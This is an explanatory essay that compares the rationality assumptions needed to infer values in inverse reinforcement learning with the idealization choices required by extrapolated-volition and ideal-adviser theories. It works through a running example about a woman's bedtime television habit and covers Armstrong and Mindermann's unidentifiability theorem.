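# Idealization parameters in extrapolated volition compared with rationality assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning

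## What are the two problems being compared?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from its behavior. Extrapolated volition is an idea from AI safety, with close relatives in moral philosophy, that a person's values are what she would want if she knew more, reasoned better or had a better character. Researchers have proposed both as ways to find out what an AI system should aim at, because people's actual choices are a poor guide to what they care about. Both also need an input that somebody has to supply beforehand. IRL needs an account of how well the observed person plans and reasons, and extrapolation needs an account of which improvements to make.

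### Reward function, policy and planner

Suppose Mara decides at eleven each evening whether to go to bed or watch another episode of a series. She watches on eight evenings out of ten, and at breakfast she is tired and says she should have gone to bed.

Her *policy* describes what she does in every situation, including the remark at breakfast and the choice at eleven. Her *reward function* assigns numbers to states and actions to represent how much she values them, such as watching an episode or having a rested morning. The *planner* maps the reward function to the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put all of a person's rationality, errors and biases into the planner. They write p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. Any pair (p, R) that yields the observed policy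 is a *decomposition* of it.

Mara's evenings have at least two natural decompositions. Perhaps she values rest more than television, but her planner fails to act on that preference when the television is on. Or perhaps she values television more, plans well, and talks about sleep at breakfast because her family expects it. Both decompositions produce the same policy, including what she says at breakfast. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, because she would welcome a television that switched itself off at eleven only if the first is correct.

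### What IRL takes in and what it returns

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first formalized inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the problem more generally. An agent computes a policy from an unknown reward function, and an observer who sees the policy has to return a reward function as close as possible to the unknown one. Theorists usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. Real observers have only a finite record of behaviour, but theorists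 often assume they see the whole policy, so that any remaining difficulty cannot come from a shortage of data.

A machine could also copy Mara's policy directly, putting on another episode eight evenings in ten. Armstrong and Mindermann list the cases where inferring the reward function is more useful: when the machine has to do better than the person, when it has to work in new surroundings, and when people need to understand what it is doing. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car. An algorithm estimates from human driving data how much weight drivers give to various features of a journey, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well by those weights. The article quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

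How accurate the reward function has to be depends on its purpose. As Skalse and Abate point out, an engineer who only wants good imitation can use a false reward function as long as it produces the right behaviour. But someone who wants to know what Mara cares about needs the reward function itself to be correct.

### The two standard rationality assumptions

Nobody observes the planner, so an IRL method has to assume something about it. A *rationality assumption* is any restriction on the planner that the observer adopts before inferring values.

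The simplest one is optimal choice, where the person takes only actions with the highest expected long-run reward. It fits Mara badly. An optimal agent mixes two actions only when they are exactly equal in value, so her split of eight evenings to two would mean she is indifferent between the episode and the sleep.

*Boltzmann rationality* allows for mistakes. On this assumption the probability that a person in situation s takes action a is

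$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a')\right)}$$

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on, with later reward discounted. Mara's tiredness tomorrow therefore counts against watching the episode tonight. The sum runs over all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. The positive constant β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If bed is one unit better than the episode, a person with β = 1 goes to bed on 73% of evenings and a person with β = 5 on more than 99%. The choice approaches a coin toss as β approaches zero and optimal choice as β grows without limit.

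The names for this constant can be confusing. Skalse and Abate call it a temperature, although a higher β means less noise. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) correctly calls it an "inverse temperature". The size of β also means little by itself, because only the product of β and the difference in value affects the choice. For example, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged.

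An observer uses the formula in reverse to infer values from frequencies. Mara's odds of choosing the episode over bed are four to one, so with β = 1 the episode's inferred value is higher by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4 units. Another positive β would change the size of that gap but not its sign. Under Boltzmann rationality, whatever a person does more often in a given situation counts as what she values more, so the model cannot represent someone who makes the same mistake most nights. Armstrong and Mindermann object that human errors are systematic and that repeated errors throw the inference off. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a separate objection that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know the exact value of every option and would make mistakes only when choosing. People with limited time and memory also make mistakes when working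 out what the options are worth.

Now suppose that the screen adds three units to the episode's apparent worth at the moment of choice. With β still at 1, the same evenings imply that bed is about 1.6 units *better*. We can't tell from the record of evenings whether the three units belong in the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function is compatible with the behaviour if the planner is unrestricted.

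Boltzmann rationality nevertheless remains the default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons between answers. Skalse and Abate list another standard model, maximal causal entropy, which applies the same exponential formula to a value function that also rewards randomness.

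### Extrapolated volition

Extrapolation proposals treat what Mara would want after some improvement as her values. The best-known version in AI safety is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky was looking for a goal that one could safely give to a superintelligent machine. In his introductory example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's usage, is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

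Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) for humankind as a whole. It is roughly what people would want in common under four conditions. The first is that we knew more, as Fred does once he learns where the diamond is. The second is that we thought faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a far simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky extends this condition to thinking *smarter*, with extra neurons if necessary.

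The third condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, hopes to outgrow his hatred, and would be horrified by the plan if he hated less, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The last condition is that we "had grown up farther together". People develop among other people, so an extrapolation that left Fred to make all his decisions alone in a padded cell would get his volition wrong.

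Other clauses deal with disagreement between the extrapolated people. Whether they would agree on much is a separate question, and *Positive Alignment* (2026), which counts CEV among its precursors, does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent end point. We can set that question aside for now because the comparison with IRL already arises for one person. Another clause that applies to a single person says the extrapolation is to proceed "as we wish that extrapolated", which leaves part of the design to the person's *meta-preferences*, her preferences about which preferences to have or how to form them.

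Yudkowsky called the procedure that does all this the *dynamic*. In 2004 he described its workings as "something complicated", but he offered three measures, ad hoc by his own account, of how the result might go wrong. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree with it, at medium distance she would need a long education before agreeing, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

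A later formulation, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, is tidier but not quite equivalent. It extrapolates each person in three directions: knowledge (knowing everything the AI knows), arguments considered (thinking as fast as the AI and considering all the arguments), and "reflectivity" (perfect self-knowledge, with better self-control or a better ability to modify oneself). It omits growing up together and narrows the wish to be a better person to something more like discipline. The two wordings could give different results for Mara. With more self-control, she presumably goes to bed at eleven. But if she wishes she were someone who frets less about sleep, a Mara closer to that person might stay up without feeling guilty.

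Moral philosophers had worked on theories of this form, usually called *ideal-adviser theories*, for decades before 2004. LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition as a moral theory lists John Harsanyi's and Peter Railton's theories among its closest antecedents. For Railton, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for the most thorough criticism that facts and logic allow. Michael Smith explains a person's reasons for action by what a fully informed and fully rational counterpart would want her to do. David Lewis identified values with what we would be disposed to desire to desire, given the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. These theories cover different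 topics (welfare, rational desire, reasons, and value in general), but each explains its topic by a specified attitude that the actual person would have after a specified improvement.

### What the template leaves open

An *idealization parameter* is any setting that such a description leaves open. Fixing all of them gives an *idealization operator*, a map from the actual person to her idealized values. *Position* (2026) uses the similar phrase "extrapolation operator" and correctly notes that accuracy and competence are already built into it. A good deal else must also be specified.

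| Parameter | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|
| Facts | Whether Mara learns everything or only what is relevant, and what makes a fact relevant |
| Manner of learning | Whether she reads that short sleep does harm, pictures it vividly, or lives through years of it |
| Order | Which facts and arguments come first, if early ones colour her view of later ones |
| Reasoning | Whether she has the same thoughts faster or acquires a more capable mind |
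| Duration | When to stop: after a week's reflection, after a lifetime's, or never |
| Traits | Which desires and dispositions to strengthen or weaken, and whose wish decides |
| Company | Whether she reflects alone or with others, and with which others |
| Permitted influences | Which changes of mind count as persuasion and which as tampering |
| Starting point | Whether to begin from Mara at eleven in the evening or Mara at breakfast |
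| Variation | What to do if the same process, run twice, ends in different places |
| Final question | Whether to ask what the improved Mara wants for herself or what she wants for the actual one |

Some of these are harder to fill in than they look. LessWrong's page, for example, allows new arguments only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain", and gives spiralling patterns of pixels as an example of something that might change a mind without being a valid argument. That condition excludes the pixels, but it is less clear whether it excludes a gifted orator. The last row also matters in practice, because an improved Mara with an altered body might need no sleep, and her own bedtime would then be no guide for the actual Mara on the sofa. Railton's formula avoids this problem by using what the improved person would want her actual self to want.

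Yudkowsky hoped that people's extrapolated wishes would determine most of the settings by rewriting the procedure used to extrapolate them. He also saw that the programmers would first have to choose a well-defined procedure, and that different satisfactory choices might lead to different stable end points, each best by its own standard. This worries critics of idealization more than it worried Yudkowsky, who was not much troubled as long as the result was a good place to live.

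An observer must choose a planner before inferring a reward function from Mara's evenings, and anyone who extrapolates her volition must fill in every row of the table before arriving at her idealized values. Is the same thing missing in both cases, so that choosing a planner already means choosing an idealization, or are the two gaps only superficially similar? And does what researchers have learned about one problem, including what they have proved about inferring rewards, help with the other?

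## Why can values not be read off behaviour alone?

Even a long record of Mara's evenings may not show whether she values rest more than television. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who already knows a person's surroundings and whole policy, and so would learn nothing from watching longer. Some ambiguities in IRL disappear once the observer has seen an optimal agent in enough different surroundings, but the one they describe may remain because the observer does not know how well the agent plans.

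### Every reward function fits

The first part of their Theorem 1 is that, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

Suppose somebody claims that Mara values only the number of lighthouses in Portugal. Nobody believes this, but it is consistent with everything she does and says if her planner ignores her values. She would still watch television eight evenings in ten and regret it at breakfast.

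The theorem also covers an observer who starts by assuming a particular planner. For any policy that planner can produce, at least one reward function would lead it to do so, so behaviour rules out a planner only if the planner could never have produced it. For example, no behaviour rules out optimal planning, because whatever Mara does is optimal under a reward function that rewards her for doing it.

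Armstrong and Mindermann put the same point in terms of probability. To work out how likely Mara's policy is if her reward function is R, an observer has to average over the planners she might have:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

The last factor is the probability of each planner before anyone observes her behaviour. The observer has to supply this prior, and without it the left-hand side is undefined.

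A cautious machine might accept that it doesn't know R and look for a course of action that does tolerably well whatever R turns out to be. This fails too. The *regret* of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for a given reward function:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^{*}_{R}(s) - V^{\pi}_{R}(s)$$

Here π is the machine's policy, the last term is the total reward it can expect from state s onwards, and V\* is what the best policy for R would earn. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy π the machine adopts,

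$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',\, R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s)$$

So there is always a reward function under which the machine's regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Let M be that largest regret, reached by policy π′ under reward function R. The machine's regret under R is the gap between the best policy and its own. Its regret under −R is at least the gap between its own policy and π′. These two gaps add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more, and Theorem 1 rules out neither R nor −R.

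Suppose the machine can switch Mara's television off at eleven or leave it on, and the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. A wrong choice then leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. If the machine switches the television off every other evening, she is 1 worse off on average whichever she prefers, and no other scheme guarantees a smaller average loss. The machine may well do better than this worst-case bound, but nothing in Mara's behaviour guarantees that it will.

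### An agent with three buttons

Stuart Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives an example in which the observer knows even more. An agent H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider can press a third, X. H's entire algorithm is to press B(0) every turn until somebody presses X, then press B(1) until somebody presses X again, and so on, and to shut off after a large number of turns.

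H may want to press B(0), and X may be something like coercive brain surgery that makes it act against its values. Or H may want to press B(1), and X frees it from social obligations that had kept it pressing B(0). Or X may change which button gives H pleasure, in which case H is fully rational throughout and its reward function counts presses of whichever button it is currently pressing. All three accounts predict every press correctly, and there are no further facts about H to discover.

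One reader of the post replied that H has no values and that the framework doesn't apply. The reader compared H to a pen, which leaves marks on paper until someone presses a button and the tip retracts, and to which nobody attributes wants. This seems fair as a remark about H. A reward function has a clearer role in a chess program, which predicts the consequences of its moves and picks the one that scores best. But a reply to another comment pointed out that the same puzzle arises there. A chess program that avoids losing its bishops might be aiming to keep them, or it might be aiming to win and have a programming error that inflates their value. According to the thread, many human values resemble H's more than we would like, since considerations that may have nothing to do with value can sway them.

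In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) question a proposal to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal by how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it optimizes for that goal. Their example is a mouse in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a cheese-seeking mouse is indistinguishable from one that wanders at random. If there is cheese, the mouse's behaviour still leaves open whether it wants this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and they make a similar case against looking for goals inside a neural network. Their conclusion is stronger than Theorem 1, which leaves open whether one of the fitting reward functions is the correct one.

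### The degenerate decompositions

The planner used to prove Theorem 1 seems contrived. Scientists always have endless hypotheses that fit their data, and they choose among them by preferring simpler ones. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* reports that Armstrong at first expected simplicity to help here too.

Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They then construct three decompositions that fit any policy π but that no one would accept as an account of a person.

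| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward function | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and just does what she does |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does in that situation, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does in that situation, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

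These *degenerate* decompositions are about as simple as a decomposition can be. Suppose the shortest program for Mara's policy π is a million bits long. Any decomposition of π can be turned back into π with a few extra bits of code that apply the planner to the reward function, so no decomposition can be much shorter than a million bits. Each degenerate decomposition consists of the program for π plus a short wrapper. For the indifferent planner, the wrapper is an instruction to ignore its input. For the greedy planner, it is a loop that compares the available actions and keeps the best. The degenerate decompositions are therefore within a small constant of the minimum length, whatever the simplest decomposition is.

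The last row of the table is the middle row with two minus signs added, and the same operation works on any decomposition. If we define the negative of a planner p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If the correct account of Mara is that she values rest but gives in to the screen, then on the negated account she values exhaustion, and her planner reverses the sign of whatever she values before applying the same weakness for the screen. Her evenings and her remark at breakfast are the same on both accounts. Adding the two minus signs takes very little code, so the accounts are nearly equal in complexity.

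This double negation matters because someone intends to take the reward function out of the pair and maximize it, and the two reward functions are exact opposites. In most sciences it would be harmless, since both versions make the same predictions and nobody would need to choose between them.

All of this depends on the programming language used to measure Kolmogorov complexity. One could invent a language in which the correct decomposition of Mara's policy is the single character "0" and every other decomposition is enormously long. Complexities measured in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is an old open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their results conditionally. They call a language *c-reasonable* if turning a decomposition into any of the degenerate ones, or into its own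 negative, never adds more than c bits. For such languages, they prove that the three degenerate decompositions lie within c bits of the simplest and that negation changes complexity by at most c. They argue that ordinary languages meet the condition for a small c because the operations are short, and I see no good reason to doubt it.

A language that favours the right answer would need something like our everyday psychology built into it, with short words for temptation and regret. But then the language's designer has supplied the assumption about Mara's planner.

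Using another measure of complexity does not obviously fix the razor. We could also penalize running time, since the greedy planner looks slow: it has to run Mara's whole policy once for every available action. But the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself, so the penalty doesn't affect it. The greedy and anti-greedy planners also avoid the penalty if they can read the reward function's source code, because they can then find the policy inside it and run it once. Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but someone could get around this by using the indifferent pair in half of Mara's situations and the greedy pair in the rest. In a note to the reposted version of Armstrong's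 post, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and is only suggestive for the complexity penalties that machine learning engineers use.

### Is the reasonable decomposition complex?

The theorems show that the degenerate decompositions are at most c bits more complex than the simplest one. The simplest could still be the reasonable decomposition, the one that fits human judgements about when people are being rational. That would matter because the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so a lead of twenty bits gives odds of about a million to one.

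Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable decomposition is much more complex than the simplest one. Proving this would require a formal definition of "reasonable", and they remark that anyone who had one would probably have solved the problem already. They give three kinds of evidence for the conjecture.

They first point out that a reasonable decomposition must contain a lot of detail. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for various goods. The planner has to specify the size of this *anchoring bias* in every situation, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This detail makes the decomposition long, but it makes the policy long too, since the policy also records what people would pay after seeing which digits. They still need to show that the decomposition requires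 more information than the policy.

Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People within one culture also disagree about what is rational. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Standard decision theory rules out this combination because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the paradox in 1974, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

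If different judges decompose the same behaviour differently, choosing one decomposition requires information about the judge. This is the best of the three arguments, but it doesn't measure how much information is needed. Seven bits are enough to pick one of a hundred equally acceptable decompositions. And even if judges disagree, the shortest program for Mara's policy might still compute it from one of the decompositions they would accept.

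The remaining evidence is that people have long looked for a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour and have not found one. Revealed preference theory in economics assumes that people choose what they prefer. This often works well enough, but people who fail to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call this record indicative but not proof. It is weak evidence about Kolmogorov complexity in particular, because nobody has searched through programs in order of length.

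I would therefore treat the conjecture as plausible but unproved. Even if it is false, the claim in the paper's title holds in a weaker form. If the reasonable decomposition were the simplest and the negated version's two minus signs added five bits, the negated version would still have about 3% of the two versions' combined weight, even though its reward function is wrong about everything. In some equally ordinary language, the negated version would be shorter.

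### Narrowing the space of planners

A more practical objection is that nobody would search through all possible planners. One commenter on Armstrong's post describes picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich with it. Under the negated reward functions, the commenter would rather have been stabbed. One morning's behaviour is enough to rule out those functions if we assume that people don't always do the opposite of what they want.

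Armstrong agrees that excluding any particular bad answer is easy and takes at most one bit. He worries that too many bad answers would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thinks that anyone who added enough constraints to exclude them all would have written the right reward function by hand. The commenter thought a few constraints would achieve more than that and proposed a scoring rule. It rewards a decomposition for predicting behaviour and for having a reward function that scores people's actual choices highly, and it penalizes complexity. This excludes the negated and indifferent cases. But Mara puts on another episode eight evenings in ten, so the rule also counts against the account on which she would rather be in bed. The rule works where people mostly do what is good for them, but whether they do is the question at issue.

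Others suggested requiring that the planner be good at maximizing the reward function, or at least better than chance. One reply is that human activity could be making some terrible future more likely in ways nobody yet understands. A machine that assumes we are better than chance at getting what we want would then have to conclude that we want that future.

Another commenter, on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, proposed assuming only that people learn. A small child offered a cupcake and a cricket may put the cricket in its mouth and cry. If by the fiftieth time it reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, we can infer that it prefers the cupcake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* has since analysed what can be inferred from a similar assumption, that the learner is *no-regret*, meaning that its average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks towards zero over time.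 In general the observer can infer only the learner's preferred action in each state, because a learner that settles on the cupcake need not reveal how it ranks the other options. The assumption is also false of some people, since a gambler may play the slot machines more reliably with every visit.

Even researchers who use the same formula to infer preferences from choices can disagree about whether a person ever makes a mistake. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. Economists in that field usually assume that people choose optimally and that their behaviour looks random only because the observer doesn't see everything that affects them. With a standard assumption about these unseen influences, this leads to the same exponential formula as Boltzmann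 rationality. On the usual Boltzmann reading with a positive β, Mara prefers television and her two early nights in ten are mistakes. On the economists' reading, bed really was better for her on those nights, perhaps because the last episode ended badly or she had a headache. A machine that put on another episode every night would correct her mistakes on the first reading, but on the second it would spoil two good evenings in ten.

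Another approach is to derive the planner from something better understood. Several research programmes in cognitive science treat people as making the best use of limited computation. On this view, many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts, or were in our ancestors' environments. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory supply a prior over planners, but object that it looks extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals. A commenter on Armstrong's post makes the same assumption by proposing to settle the three-button case by whether pressing X lowers H's evolutionary fitness, a test that would also class a couple as malfunctioning if they used contraception because they didn't want children.

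This objection seems to me decisive against taking people's goals from evolution, but less so against the idea of limited computation. One can assume that Mara uses her attention sparingly without assuming that she devotes it to reproduction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats a planner of roughly this kind, an agent who maximizes utility but incurs an attention cost. It gives inequalities that hold exactly when some combination of utility and attention cost explains the agent's choices in several environments. The method produces a set of possible utilities and attention costs. If Mara overlooks something, it may have mattered little to her or been hard to notice, and the method can keep both explanations.

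### How people read one another

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Most of Mara's friends would say that she wants more sleep and has trouble turning the television off. If behaviour fits every reward function, how can they infer what she wants?

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem also applies to her friends. Since simplicity and observation are not enough, people who reach the same verdict must share further assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hold that people do not learn them from observation. That claim is a little too strong as psychology, since a child could pick up a habit of interpretation by copying its parents, though observation can't show that the habit is correct.

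Success at predicting people supports a view of their policy, but not a particular split of that policy into a planner and a reward function. Suppose the habit seems to work, and Mara is delighted when her sister gives her blackout curtains. Her delight is also behaviour, so it is already part of the policy that every decomposition reproduces. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. Ascribing preferences to a person in order to satisfy those preferences has a different purpose, and the ascription that predicts best or most simply need not be a good one to act on.

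The agreement also has limits. One of Armstrong's commenters points out that people read each other well mainly within groups of similar people, and that dealings between random strangers would be mostly puzzling. We would expect this if the agreement rests on shared assumptions.

### The model of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because it removes every difficulty about data and computation, yet he thinks it remains wide open. He says it is still very tough even if the person makes fairly simple decisions in a simple toy universe.

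A perfectly accurate model of Mara would only copy her, even though a more accurate model is normally better in machine learning. If a machine is to do better than she does, it needs a way to decide which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard, and in IRL the model of her mistakes provides this. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

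The error model is hard to get by the usual methods because engineers train a model by rewarding accurate predictions, and accuracy doesn't distinguish the good part of a decision from the bad part. Existing error models, such as Boltzmann rationality, are mostly very simple. Christiano doubts that human decisions are a rational core with noise on top, and expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as writing a complete model of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports his view that an error model is needed, but it doesn't establish how long the model must be, which they address only in their conjecture.

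IRL can still work where people behave close to rationally and a crude error model is nearly right. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be its largest published application, in which a team fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps and raised its measure of route quality by 16–24%. Drivers make mistakes, but few regularly choose routes they later regret. Christiano also gives driving from one place to another as an example of a narrow enough domain, in contrast to designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. For decisions like those, he thinks cognitive science might one day provide the missing model of mistakes, but is much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

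## Why do facts about a person not settle how to idealize them?

Extrapolation takes Mara's values to be what she would want after some improvement, so it seems not to need a model of her mistakes that sorts her present behaviour into values and errors. Once the improvement is fully specified, what she would want afterwards is a question about her psychology. But even a complete account of her psychology doesn't settle which improvement to specify.

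The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose Mara, who thinks of herself as an altruist, plans to give $10,000 to charity, then learns to her dismay that the novel would convert her too. Her idealized values favour keeping the money if her idealization includes reading the novel, and giving it away if the idealization is otherwise the same but leaves the novel out. Mara would say the novel had enlightened her, but only after reading it. Even someone who knew how she would respond to every book ever written would still not know whether this one would enlighten her or brainwash her.

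Carlsmith uses the novel to question a theory he calls *idealizing subjectivism*, which holds that something is valuable relative to a person because she would favour it after some idealization. On this theory, the idealization procedure's output defines Mara's values, so we cannot rate procedures by how accurately they detect values that exist independently of them. Nor can we hold her values fixed while improving the rest of her, as an engineer could with a robot whose goal is written in its code. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure: without reference to her attitudes, by the attitudes she has now, or by the attitudes she would have once idealized.

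### Why idealize at all?

Idealization is a compromise that ties Mara's good to her attitudes while leaving room for error. She could avoid choosing how to idealize by treating whatever she currently wants as good for her. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, objects to the moral version of this idea, on which disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for you, because nobody could then be mistaken about right and wrong, and reflection would have no purpose. At the other extreme, Mara's good could have nothing to do with her attitudes, but Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why she should then take any interest in it.

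In *Why idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch argues that subjectivists are not entitled to this compromise. We replace a watch's battery because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to replace the battery. Similarly, improving Mara's information makes sense if there are independent facts about what is good for her, but subjectivists deny that there are. Enoch suspects that they start from actual desires, notice that these give absurd results, and idealize the desires to avoid those results. He makes an exception for theorists who openly revise the ordinary understanding of value instead of claiming to describe it.

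Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that subjectivists have a better reason to idealize. A desire based on false information is a desire for the option as the person imagines it, not as it is. Sobel compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers vary the order of tasting and have her cleanse her palate between flavours, and they can do this without any prior view about which flavour she should prefer. The independent fact they are trying to get right is what each flavour is like for her, and her own preference then determines the result.

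This seems to be a good answer to Enoch, but it only justifies improvements that give Mara a more accurate picture of her options. It doesn't justify making her calmer or more empathetic, or giving her the character she wishes she had, as CEV would.

A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's earlier work, quotes Enoch and wonders how relevant his objection is to CEV. The doubt is reasonable. Someone looking for a safe goal for a machine could adopt extrapolation without claiming that it makes anything valuable, but they would still need a reason to prefer one extrapolation to another.

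### Can one person know what every life is like?

Full information is the most promising way to idealize someone without consulting her attitudes. The main argument for it, which Carlsmith gives, is that a person with all the facts has no reason to put off a decision in case she learns something new. On the usual version, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review, a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, with her imagination as well as her intellect, her situation and the various ways her life might go.

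Sobel himself had earlier called this approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He doubted that anyone could get an accurate impression of every possible first kiss. After many of them, a person can no longer experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anyone would. In the ice-cream test, a glass of water deals with this problem. Erasing her memory after each kiss might do the same here, but she would have to remember all the kisses to rank them, and with all those memories she might find any single kiss less exciting than a beginner would.

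Murphy (1999) quotes a more general worry from the same paper, that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Mara has only a few free hours in an evening, which is partly why she cares how she spends them. If she had vividly lived through ten thousand lives, she might not feel the loss of one evening. In 2009 Sobel still thought informed desire was the most plausible account of well-being available, but he acknowledged that objections like these needed an answer.

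Connie Rosati raises related doubts in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She starts from the common thought that we could evaluate our options well if we had enough information about them all at once, and she questions whether Mara should accept the verdict of a fully informed self. According to Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati objects that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, although the person may have ideals about what kind of person to be that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are among a person's motives. That seems right, but then the person's motives conflict with one another, and we may not be able to tell from information alone which should give way.

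Carlsmith illustrates the question of authority by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, and the closest it can come to explaining the appeal is to compare it to abstract jazz. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, which the being regards as a ridiculous mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that created the being. He doubts that this settles what is valuable relative to him now, just as a dog's owner would hardly consult a galaxy-brained descendant of the dog about whether to put the dog down.

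### What full information leaves open

Even if one mind could hold all the information, it would still have to weigh its values against each other. Carlsmith, following David Hume, argues that if the facts Mara already knows don't settle what to want for its own sake, it is hard to see how more facts could. If she is torn between giving the $10,000 to strangers and spending it on her sister, she might learn exactly what the money would do in each case and remain just as torn.

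Philosophers often describe moral reflection as a search for *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Someone still has to decide how much weight a simple principle gets against a strong intuition. One suggestion is to borrow the standards that work in science and mathematics, where we can check the answers. But if scientists favour simple theories because the truth is often simple, that reason doesn't apply to morality, which according to subjectivists has no independent truth.

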